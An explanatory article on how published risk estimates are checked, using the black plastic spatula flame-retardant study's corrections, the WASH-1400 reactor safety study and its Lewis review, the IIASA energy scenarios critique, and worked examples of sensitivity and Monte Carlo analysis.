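# Checking published risk calculations: released code, sensitivity analysis and outside error-finding

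## What it takes to check a risk estimate

A risk estimate is a number, or a distribution of numbers, for how likely or how large a harm is, or for when a hazardous event will happen. Governments set exposure limits, license reactors and plan for epidemics partly on the basis of such estimates, and most people who rely on them never see the calculation. To check an estimate, someone outside the team has to see the inputs, repeat the calculation and find out which assumptions affect the answer most. Outside reviewers did this for reactor safety studies in the 1970s, and others have since done it for asteroid impacts, climate damages, epidemics and the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the models behind these estimates have thousands of lines of code, but a calculation short enough to redo by hand can show the parts of a risk estimate and several of the ways it can go wrong.

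### The black plastic utensils

In September 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published *From e-waste to living space*, a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods by Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024). Two of them were at the Seattle advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and one was at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They suspected that old electronics casings were being recycled into spatulas and toys. They screened 203 products for bromine, analysed those with more than 50 parts per million, and found flame retardants in 85% of the analysed products. They also estimated that a cook would take in a median of 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one compound, BDE-209, from contaminated kitchen utensils.

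They compared this estimated intake of 34,700 ng a day with the reference dose, the daily amount that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects a person could take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. For BDE-209, the reference dose is 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight. They gave the total for a 60 kg adult as 42,000 ng a day and wrote that the estimated intake "would approach" it. But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000, so the estimated intake is 8% of the reference dose rather than 83%.

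Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's office for science and society, made the error widely known in *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, published on 6 December 2024 according to *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024). He was probably not the first to notice it. Toxic-Free Future's *Study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025) says the authors sent the journal a correction on 26 November, after unnamed scientists alerted them. RNZ's *Error in viral black plastic spatula study results in ten-fold overestimation* (2024) reported that New Zealand's food safety agency also spotted the error and wrote to the journal. The episode later inspired an AI-run search for similar mistakes in other papers.

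The journal posted the correction on 15 December. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024) changed "would approach" to "remains an order of magnitude lower than" and stated that the error "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". Toxic-Free Future pointed out that the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. That is a fair defence of the main finding, which rests on laboratory measurements of what was in the plastic, but a weaker defence of the exposure estimate, which did appear in the abstract and bore on whether to throw out the spatula, the question most readers had.

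That estimate turned out to be wrong as well. The authors had taken their method from a 2018 experiment at the University of Birmingham, and in July 2025 they reported that they had misread its formula. The new calculation, in Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2025), multiplies a factor of 0.27 by the median concentration in the contaminated utensils and by the share of the compound that passes into hot oil:

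0.27 × 250,000 ng/g × 0.117 = 7,897.5 ng a day

The 0.27 must be in grams a day for the answer to be in nanograms a day. The intake, rounded to 7,900 nanograms a day, is 1.9% of the reference dose. The two corrections lowered the estimate from 83% of the reference dose to 8%, and then to under 2%. The authors again said their core findings stood.

### Five places for an error

A risk estimate has five parts, and any of them can contain a mistake. The inputs here are the measured concentrations, the transfer rate, the body weight and the reference dose. The model form is the set of relations between them, including the assumption that a utensil in a pan behaves like plastic soaking in hot oil. The code carries out the calculation, which in this case is a few multiplications. The last two parts are the result and the wording used to explain it to readers.

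The 42,000 error was in a single multiplication, which can loosely be classed as a fault in the code. The misread formula was a fault in the model form. The phrase "would approach" accurately described a wrong number, so no editor could have caught the error by reading the sentence alone. Wording can also be wrong when the numbers are right. RNZ reported that the researchers had found flame retardants in about 85% of 203 products. They had found them in 17 of the 20 products chosen for full analysis because they were high in bromine. Those 17 were about 8% of the 203.

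### Four kinds of check

An *arithmetic check* means redoing a published calculation from its stated inputs to see whether the result follows. This requires only that the paper include the inputs and the formula. Schwarcz only had to multiply 7,000 by 60 to check the published 42,000. The intake figure was harder to check because the concentrations were in supplementary tables and the formula was in another team's paper. The correction of that error came more than six months after the first correction. Awkward units also make slips harder to see. In *Black spatulas*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2025) complained about this, noting that 7,000 nanograms is 7 micrograms and that people find numbers of that size much easier to work with. Arithmetic checks are good at finding dropped zeros and confused units, but they can't detect a bad measurement or an unsuitable formula, because the arithmetic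 can be correct in both cases.

*Reproduction* means running the authors' code on their data and getting their published results. The authors have to release the code and data, along with a record of the software versions they used. In *Sustainable computational science*, Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues (2017) list mistakes that reproduction rules out, such as a mistyped parameter, the wrong input file, or a program that someone updated without revising its description in the paper. They also stress that success proves little, since it shows that the authors kept good records but not that the model is right. If Liu and colleagues had released a spreadsheet with the slip in it, everyone who ran it would also have got 42,000.

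Checkers often can't even obtain and run the code behind a paper. Rougier and colleagues cite a survey in which Christian Collberg's team tried to do so for 515 papers and succeeded for 102.

*Re-implementation* means writing the model again from its description, without the original code, and comparing the results. Rougier and colleagues call this replication and consider it much stronger evidence than reproduction, because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same programming mistake. It requires a complete description, which is often missing. Two of the journal's contributors wanted to use a published model of the brain whose 6,000 lines of code would not compile. They took three months to rebuild it in 250 lines and found that the paper describing it was partly inaccurate. The original code is still useful, because without it a disagreement between two versions can be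 very hard to trace. Re-implementation can also miss a mistake in the description itself. A second team that worked from the misread formula would also have arrived at 34,700.

There is now decent evidence on how much the release of code matters. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, drew 600 papers at random from 62 journals and tried to recover their published numbers. They obtained both data and code for only a fifth of them. The share of papers whose numbers they could match exactly fell steeply as the authors supplied less:

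| What the checkers had | Exact match | Exact or within 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Data only, so new code | 43% | 73% |
| Neither, so a rebuilt dataset and new code | 11% | 38% |

Selection may explain some of that gap, since careful teams are probably more willing to share. The papers are also ordinary social science, not risk models. Still, a quarter of the papers that came with all their materials could not be fully reproduced, which is a reason for caution about taking a published figure on trust.

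A *robustness test* checks whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the data, the parameters or the form of the model. The checker needs the data and enough knowledge of the subject to judge which changes are reasonable. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study within a narrow tolerance, but 74% led to the same conclusion. So a precise figure is usually more sensitive to the choice of analysis than the conclusion it supports.

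The utensil estimate also depends on which utensils are counted. The 7,900 ng figure is a median over four utensils. It leaves out three in which the laboratory could not measure the compound and two peelers that would never touch hot oil. Mark Jones, an industrial chemist who campaigned for a retraction, tried other choices in *A Failed Quest*. If all nine utensils count, with zeros for the five excluded ones, the average is 3,480 ng. If only spatulas count as going into hot oil, the estimate falls to 176 ng. Spread over all 109 kitchen utensils in the study, it is 14.5 ng. The highest of these four estimates is more than 500 times the lowest, but all are below 2% of the reference dose.

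The paper's other comparison is weaker. Liu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the intake exceeded what people get from dust and diet. The US toxic-substances agency ATSDR cites an estimate of 7.1 ng per kilogram a day for adults' total intake of PBDEs, the chemical family that includes BDE-209. That is 426 ng a day for a 60 kg adult, and two of the four figures are above it and two are below. Jones overlooks this because he treats the reference dose itself as the measure of intake from dust and diet. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides estimated different things. Liu and colleagues wanted a worst case for someone who cooks with a contaminated utensil, while Jones's lowest figures describe the average utensil in a shop. Both are reasonable to estimate, but the paper's original wording did not make clear enough which one its number represented.

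Other fields use these words differently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) reserves "replication" for tests with independent data. Such tests are rarely possible for the risk of a reactor meltdown or an asteroid strike, so people who check risk estimates rely on the four checks above. Passing one check is weak evidence that an estimate would pass the others. In a research programme that included both of the 2026 studies, the Center for Open Science found only modest correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability.

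### Moving one input at a time

A sensitivity table shows how the result changes when each input changes, usually with the others held constant. The intake as a share of the reference dose is the intake divided by the product of body weight and reference dose. The range to try for the reference dose comes from its history. In *Decabromodiphenyl ether (BDE-209)* (2008), the EPA based the reference dose on mice that received a single dose of 2.22 mg per kilogram soon after birth and showed no effect that the agency counted as adverse. The agency divided this dose by 300: a factor of 10 in case humans are more sensitive than mice, another 10 for differences between people, and 3 because the mice got only one dose. (People who find errors also make them, and Lumley, explaining the same derivation, mistakenly wrote that 2.22 mg was the highest dose in the experiment. Mice given 20.1 mg per kilogram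 developed lasting changes in behaviour.) The agency's earlier value, from 1987, was 10,000 ng, and the agency describes the uncertainty in any reference dose as "spanning perhaps an order of magnitude".

| Change from the first correction | Intake (ng/day) | Body weight (kg) | Reference dose (ng/kg/day) | Intake as share of reference dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34,700 | 60 | 7,000 | 8.3% |
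| Intake from the second correction | 7,900 | 60 | 7,000 | 1.9% |
| Heavier adult | 34,700 | 90 | 7,000 | 5.5% |
| Small child | 34,700 | 15 | 7,000 | 33% |
| EPA's 1987 reference dose | 34,700 | 60 | 10,000 | 5.8% |
| Reference dose ten times lower | 34,700 | 60 | 700 | 83% |
| Small child and lower reference dose | 34,700 | 15 | 700 | 330% |

The row with a reference dose of 700 gives 83%, the same share that the multiplication error produced, so the error was about as large as the whole uncertainty that the EPA attaches to its reference dose. No single change takes the intake past the reference dose. The last row changes two inputs together and goes far past it, though the intake should fall along with the weight, since a small child presumably eats less fried food than an adult. With the second correction's 7,900 ng, even this combination reaches only 75% of the reference dose. One-at-a-time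 tables miss such combinations, and variance-based methods were developed to capture them by changing all the inputs at once.

### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation uses random cases instead of hand-picked ones. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain input. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model, stores the answer and repeats this thousands of times. The stored answers form a distribution for the result.

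Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three factors in the corrected intake formula has a 95% chance of lying between a quarter of its published value and four times it. Suppose also that the factors vary independently and that each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median of the simulated intakes, the value with half the draws on each side, is then still 7,900 ng a day. The mean is about 16,700, more than twice as high, because a low draw can be at most 7,900 below the median, while a high one can be 80,000 above it. About 73% of the draws lie below the mean. For a lognormal result, the mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, here about 1.22.

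The median describes a typical case, while the mean is the figure to multiply by the number of people to estimate a population's total intake. Confusing them can cause as large an error as dropping a zero. *A Failed Quest* charges that the original 34,700 came from averaging all 20 analysed products, including toys and hair accessories, and was not the median for kitchen utensils. Jones puts the true median for the kitchen and serving items at 4,100 ng. The original authors deny the charge, but an arithmetic check favours Jones. Dividing 34,700 by 0.27 and by 0.117 gives a concentration of about 1,098 mg per kilogram, and the average over all 20 products was 1,095. The match could be a coincidence, as the authors say they were working from a misread formula at the time.

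The upper tail of a simulated distribution needs particular care. In the example, about 6 draws in 10,000 exceed the reference dose of 420,000 ng. With the uncorrected estimate of 34,700 ng and the same spreads, about 2 in 100 do. The second correction therefore cut the chance of exceeding the reference dose by a factor of about 35, although it cut the estimate only by a factor of four. The tail also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In roughly 12 draws in 10,000, the transfer rate is above 100%, which would mean the plastic released more flame retardant than it contained. These impossible draws are among the most likely to fall in the tail.

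Random draws also complicate reproduction. A program can repeat its draws exactly if it starts from a recorded number, called a seed. But in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, Benureau and Rougier (2017) show that the same seed gave different ten-step random walks before and after a change to the Python programming language, so researchers should also publish the exact version they used. One seed, 439, produced ten upward steps in a row. Benureau and Rougier advise repeating a simulation with many seeds before believing any pattern in it, which is quite relevant to a result that depends on six draws in 10,000.

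Running more draws does not reduce *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about the form of the model rather than the values put into it. The Birmingham team measured the transfer rate by holding pieces of plastic in olive oil at 160°C for 15 minutes, which Schwarcz, in the McGill University article, thought "hardly a mimic" of cooking with a spatula. A bigger doubt comes from the second correction, in which Liu and colleagues disclosed that the four utensil samples behind the 7,900 ng came from the grips, and said they did not know whether grips touch hot oil in use. Jones argues that they do not, in which case the intake by this route is zero and every draw in the simulation is too high. A modeller could give that possibility a probability and blend the two models, but would have to choose the probability by judgement. It would be more useful to test the end of the spatula that goes in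 the pan.

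## 1975 to 1984: Outside reviews of reactor and energy models

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ordered an estimate of how often a reactor core would melt and how many people would die as a result. No core had ever melted at a commercial plant of the kind in use. The estimate needed thousands of numbers, compared with three for the utensil estimate. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took about 60 people three years and cost four million dollars.

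The commission had an answer in mind for the new study, which its general manager thought would "bury" a 1957 report called WASH-740, according to Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. WASH-740 had put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, with only a poll of experts to suggest that it was very unlikely. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in January 1975 and published Rasmussen's final report that October.

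In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance per year of a core melt somewhere in the country. Officials had long assumed a chance closer to 1 in a million per reactor, so the estimate was higher than the study's sponsors had hoped.

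### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the probability of a core melt by counting past ones, so they calculated it from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count. They used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward in time. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and each path ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. A *fault tree* is used to calculate the probability at a branch by tracing a system's failure back to the broken components and human errors that could cause it.

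Two kinds of logical gate join the parts of a fault tree. An "or" gate fails if any of its inputs fails, so small probabilities roughly add. An "and" gate fails only if all of its inputs fail, so the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

Here is a small tree with invented numbers. A pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two pumps stand ready to replace the lost water, each on its own line, and one is enough. A line fails if its pump does not start (6 in 1,000) or if a maintenance worker has left its valve shut (4 in 1,000). The "or" gate therefore gives about 1 in 100 for each line, and the "and" gate gives 1 in 10,000 for both. The path from burst pipe to melted core has this probability:

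1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million per reactor-year

The second multiplication is right only if one line is no more likely to fail when the other has failed. But the worker who left one valve shut may well have left both shut, which engineers call a common cause failure. If β is the share of each line's failures whose cause disables both lines, the chance of losing both is 0.01β + (0.01(1 − β))².

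| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both lines fail | Core melt by this path, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 925,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

If 1% of the failures have a common cause, the calculated chance of total failure doubles. A common cause also reduces the benefit of spare equipment. A third pump line would cut the chance of total failure a hundredfold if all failures were independent, but only by about 7% if 10% of them had a common cause that also disabled the third line.

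Manufacturers greatly underestimated the risk of failure. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency were less than 1 in 400 trillion. Independent experts, by Wellock's account, put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. At the Kahl reactor in West Germany, engineers had found that none of the new relays in the shutdown circuit would open properly, because their plastic coating had not cured.

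### The Lewis review

Rasmussen's team tried to allow for common causes, and their method became the most notorious part of the study. In 1977, after Representative Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about WASH-1400, the agency appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, and its review took a year.

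Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were harshest about the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to drop into the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. Rasmussen's team took complete independence as their lower bound, which gives 10⁻¹² for three rods. For the upper bound they assumed that when one rod fails, all of them fail 1% of the time, which gives 10⁻⁶. They then took the square root of the product:

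√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the procedure's result. An absurdly low lower bound also makes the result smaller. For four rods, the lower bound would be 10⁻¹⁶ and the result 10⁻¹¹, a hundred times smaller, although the common cause that could stop all the rods would be just as likely. The NRC's staff had kept defending the calculation, and the reviewers told them they should long since have given up this "stubborn defense of this indefensible calculation".

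NRC staff had meanwhile made a cruder estimate from experience, counting the German relay fault as one failure in 659 reactor-years and assuming that such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks. That gives a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that a reactor fails to shut down when it needs to, which Lewis and colleagues put at four to five times the WASH-1400 figure. Nobody should have used the method behind the WASH-1400 figure, but the input it produced was low by a factor of about five, a far smaller error than such a method would be expected to produce.

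Another of their examples is the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Four relief valves failed five and a half hours into the fire. Rasmussen's team estimated how likely the valves had been to fail earlier, when the reactor was hotter and losing them would have been more dangerous. They assumed that the valves failed at random, at a constant rate, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. Using the observed time as the average always gives a 63% chance of earlier failure, since 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. In fact the valves ran on compressed air and failed when their shared tank ran out. The reviewers compared the team's reasoning to arguing that a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

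Simple arithmetic was enough to find some of the errors. Commenters on the 1974 draft worried that groundwater could carry strontium-90 into rivers after a meltdown. Rasmussen's team replied that even in a fairly small river, flowing at 13,000 cubic feet per second, the concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues read a release of more than 100 curies a day from the study's own graph and calculated a concentration about ten times the limit. The river carries about 32 billion litres a day, so 100 curies a day would produce a concentration of about 3.1 billionths of a curie per litre, against a limit of 0.3 billionths.

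The reviewers also made slips. To illustrate the value of independent barriers, they imagined an accident that requires three events, each with a probability of 1 in 100. They wrote that the first two events would occur some 10,000 times before the accident reached even a 1% probability. By their own numbers, the first two events need to coincide only once, because the third then has a 1% chance of following.

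### A text too hard to check

Most readers of WASH-1400 never got as far as redoing a calculation. It was nearly a foot thick, with a main report, eleven appendices and no index. Lewis and colleagues compared following a subject from one appendix to the next to searching for the verb in a German sentence. About thirty pages on common cause failures appeared twice, word for word, and another appendix referred readers to both copies with no note that they were identical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued an errata sheet that changed 5000 to 15,000 in one table and 1.5 to 1/5 in the footnotes to some figures.

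The reviewers objected to how the team handled good outside comments, though they also complained that much of what the team received did not deserve attention. One company's reviewers had found 45 deficiencies in the draft. They judged that the final report's appendix of replies addressed 23 of these, 14 of them adequately.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) made a more serious charge, drawing on internal memoranda the advocacy group had obtained about how WASH-1400 should treat quality control in reactor construction. One option was to collect only evidence that quality control worked, and the other was to use what inspectors had actually found. Their writer recommended the second, but the final report left out the section on quality control, and the group's director, Daniel Ford, accused the team of deliberate dishonesty. Lewis's panel found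 that accusation "without merit" but said that even considering the first option deserved "strong disapprobation". One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from that part of the review. Because the missing section was not published, outsiders could not judge whether the omission mattered.

### The size of the doubt

The reviewers' main conclusion was that they could not tell whether the probability of a core melt in WASH-1400 was too high or too low. The study team had neglected some common causes of failure, which lowered the estimate. They had also given plant workers little credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry did, which raised it. The reviewers were sure that the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5 either way, was too small, but they declined to give a better number.

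Operating experience was little help in checking the published melt rate. Large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the published figure, there would have been a 5% chance of no melts in that time.

The team mostly used lognormal distributions and reported medians, which some readers took for means. For a lognormal distribution with a given median, understating the uncertainty also understates the mean, which is the figure needed for expected deaths. If a factor of 5 either way covers 90% of the probability, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,400 per reactor-year. If it takes a factor of 20 to cover 90%, the mean is 5.2 times the median, or about 1 in 3,800. Lewis and colleagues regarded the confusion of median and mean as a matter of clarity and passed over it quickly,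 which seems too generous given that they thought the error bars were too narrow.

Little of this doubt reached the public, because most people who read any of the report read the separate Executive Summary. Its graphs compared reactor accidents with air crashes, dam failures and hurricanes. According to the text below them, other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to cause large numbers of deaths. A footnote explained that the nuclear curve included only people who died soon after the accident. Several commenters asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities", but the team did not.

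The label made a large difference. According to the summary, an accident with ten or more early deaths has a probability of 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, so at a probability of 1 in a million the curve must show fewer than ten deaths. For an accident of that same probability, a table several pages later gives 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Ten years at that rate would be 1,700 cancers. The team correctly replied that 170 would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers a year that the exposed population would get anyway, but the graphs were about deaths, not whether they could be detected.

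### What the Commission withdrew

On 18 January 1979 the NRC issued a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to the responsible committees of Congress. People often describe it as a rejection of WASH-1400. The commissioners in fact treated the parts of the study differently:

| Part of WASH-1400 | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|
| Executive Summary | Withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" |
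| Estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident | No longer regarded it as reliable |
| Review of the draft | Agreed that it had been inadequate |
| Component parts of the study | Told staff to use them where the data and methods were good enough |
| Probabilistic risk assessment as a method | Supported its wider use in regulation |

The accompanying instructions allowed staff to use the study's probabilities to compare one design with another, but not as the main basis of any regulatory decision. Staff could not use its model of an accident's consequences to license a particular site until someone had refined the model and tested its sensitivity. They also had to review past licensing decisions to see which had relied on the study. From then on, the agency was to send a copy of the Lewis review with every copy of WASH-1400.

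The statement closely follows the reviewers, who had called the method sound and urged the agency to use it more, though von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show that the risk of a meltdown was far below what experience had already ruled out. Its effect inside the agency was more discouraging than its wording. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for students from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes an official who remembered "a chilling effect on the staff".

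### The case for the study

The nuclear industry thought the critics were wrong about the direction of the error. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity companies, sponsored a comparison of the Lewis review with its own earlier, more detailed reviews. Its contractor concluded that the WASH-1400 results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, and that the mean was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. EPRI had an obvious interest in that answer, but the same comparison found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's analysts agreed with the reviewers' central criticism. On *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen also agreed about the uncertainty.

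About two months after the policy statement, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial core melt. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as major contributors to the risk, while regulators were concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident revived the study's reputation, and the commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment.

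The accident gave less support to the study's estimate of how often a core would melt. If American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one melt was 2.5% at the published rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 12% at the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000. If the true rate was twelve times lower than published, as the industry comparison suggested was likely, the chance was about 0.2%. One accident is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that the study was very pessimistic. The study's trees had been good at ranking the ways a reactor could fail, which requires only that the errors in different branches be roughly similar in size. Estimating the absolute probability is much harder, because similar errors in every branch can leave the ranking intact and still make the total wrong.

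WASH-1400 had examined two plants and extended the results to 98 others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's successor study, NUREG-1150, examined five. Its analysts asked panels of experts for probability distributions on the most uncertain inputs, carried these through the calculation by Monte Carlo simulation and published the spread of results. This was close to the Lewis reviewers' request that errors be made explicit and followed through each stage. The commission also changed its review process. After publishing a draft in 1989, it had its research office set up a special committee, with members from the United States, Germany and Sweden, to examine the methods, data and conclusions. The commission planned to base its severe-accident policy partly on the study and wanted the criticism on record first.

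### The IIASA energy model

Critics of WASH-1400 could at least inspect its event trees and fault trees. A large computer model is harder to examine, and one of the first thorough checks of such a model came from inside the organisation that had built it. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published *Energy in a Finite World* in 1981 after seven years of work. It centred on two scenarios for the world's energy supply and demand up to 2030, which the modellers had produced with a set of linked computer models. Governments were meant to use the scenarios as they would a risk estimate, as an objective basis for decisions about nuclear power and fossil fuels.

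Bill Keepin had the access that outsiders lacked because he was working at the institute, which issued his critique as one of its own working papers. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) called some of the study's major conclusions "not scientifically justified". A longer version followed in the journal *Policy Sciences*.

Keepin first tested the models as a black box, comparing their inputs with their outputs. He built miniature scenarios, which he called "scenariettes", and compared them with the official ones. If a few lines of arithmetic on the inputs reproduce a model's output, the model adds very little. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984) concluded that several principal results were in effect informal judgements, which the modellers had entered as data and which passed through the models unchanged. He also used a sensitivity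 analysis to test the institute's claim that its findings were robust. In a shorter article in *Nature* in 1984, Keepin and Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, reported that small changes in assumed costs could overturn the projected mix of energy sources.

The supply model could merely repeat its inputs and still give very different results when they changed slightly, because it used linear programming. It searched for the cheapest mix of sources that met demand within limits set by the modellers. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the world needs 100 units of energy, nuclear power costs 50 per unit, coal costs 52, and the modeller limits nuclear to 60 units.

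| Cost of nuclear | Cost of coal | Nuclear units | Coal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 52 | 60 | 40 |
| 51.5 | 52 | 60 | 40 |
| 52.5 | 52 | 0 | 100 |

In the first three rows, the answer of 60 is just the limit the modeller set. Someone who tested only those costs would call the result robust. A further rise of 2% makes coal the cheaper source, and nuclear power falls to zero. Real energy models have many more sources and limits, which make the jumps smaller, but a result can still be at a limit or close to the point where another source becomes cheaper without the user noticing. A sensitivity test finds the problem only if it changes the right input by enough.

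IIASA's defenders answered in the same journal the same year with a 25-page rebuttal, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios?* (1984). They objected that Keepin had dealt only with the quantitative analysis, which was one part of a much broader study. They also saw the dispute as a continuation of the old quarrel between supporters of "hard" energy paths, built on large power stations, and "soft" ones, built on efficiency and renewable sources. The institute had said from the start that its scenarios were not predictions.

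Anyone with the files could settle whether the outputs repeated the inputs by running the models. Good engineering and sensible reasoning elsewhere in the study would not change the result, and neither would a critic's politics, though both are fair points to raise. The defence that the numbers were only part of the study is also weaker than it sounds, because Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, called the two scenarios the most visible part of the report. He had worked with the models and in 1984 had written an account of operating them. In the 1992 paper he compared the scenarios with newer projections from other groups, and he began by acknowledging the reverberations of the articles by Keepin and Wynne.

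## 1990 to 2014: Sensitivity tables and what they miss

Keepin and Wynne reported that a small change in assumed costs could overturn the IIASA energy scenarios. Most modellers test their own work more methodically, with a sensitivity table that changes one input at a time. A model with ten inputs needs 21 runs, one for the baseline and two for each input's low and high values, and the cause of any change in the result is obvious. The table misses the effects of changing several inputs together, as the utensil example showed, and in a real risk estimate several inputs are nearly always wrong at once.

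Andrea Saltelli, who worked on model quality at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has spent years trying to talk modellers out of this habit. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, argued against it geometrically. Suppose each of two inputs can range from −1 to 1, so the possible combinations fill a square. The table's points are the centre of the square and the middle of each side. They all lie within the largest circle that fits in the square, and none is near a corner. With three inputs, the square becomes a cube and the circle a sphere, and the same construction works for any number of inputs.

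| Number of inputs | Share of the input space inside the sphere | Corners outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 4 |
| 3 | 52% | 8 |
| 5 | 16% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1,024 |

In a plain-language summary of a later survey, Saltelli (2016) compared leaving the other 99.75% unexplored to "a state of total blindness" about the model. That overstates the problem, because a thousand random points don't fill any of the volume either, and a one-at-a-time table is adequate for an additive model, in which the effect of each input is the same whatever the others are. The geometry shows which region the table leaves out, but whether results there differ from what the table suggests depends on the model. Still, most of the plausible cases are in that region. With ten inputs, a combination drawn at random is typically about 1.8 units from the centre, while no point in the table is more than 1 unit away.

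### A table full of zeros

A model with two inputs shows how badly the table can fail. Let the result Y be X1 × X2, where each input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The baseline sets both inputs to zero. Moving either one to −1 or 1 while the other stays at zero still gives Y = 0. All five runs give zero, so the table suggests that neither input matters, even though Y can be anything from −1 to 1.

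Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together and divides the variation in the result among them. The usual version divides up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the underlying decomposition in 1990. The *first-order index* of an input Xi is:

V[E(Y|Xi)] / V(Y)

To calculate it, hold Xi at one value, let all the other inputs vary, and average the results. Repeat this for other values of Xi. The variance of those averages, divided by the whole variance of Y, is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of Xi. (Specialists can get this backwards. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, give the right formula but describe it as the share still outstanding after the input is fixed.)

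The *total index* works from the other direction. Writing X~i for all the inputs except Xi, it is:

E[V(Y|X~i)] / V(Y)

For the total index of an input Xi, the analyst holds all the other inputs fixed, measures how much the output Y still varies, and averages that over all their settings. The index covers Xi's own effect and its interactions, meaning every effect that depends on Xi together with at least one other input.

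In the example, each input has a variance of 1/3 and Y has a variance of 1/9. For any value of X1, the average of Y is X1 × 0 = 0, so the averages don't vary and the first-order index of X1 is 0. For any value of X2, the variance of Y is X2²/3, which averages 1/9, the full variance of Y, so the total index of X1 is 1. X2 has the same two indices. All of the variance comes from the interaction, which doesn't show up in either the table or the first-order indices. Anyone who reports only first-order indices should at least add them up, because a sum below 1 means that there are interactions.

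The failure is less severe when the baseline is further from zero:

| Average of each input | First-order index of each | Total index of each | Share of variance from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| One standard deviation above zero | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Three standard deviations above zero | 0.47 | 0.53 | 5% |

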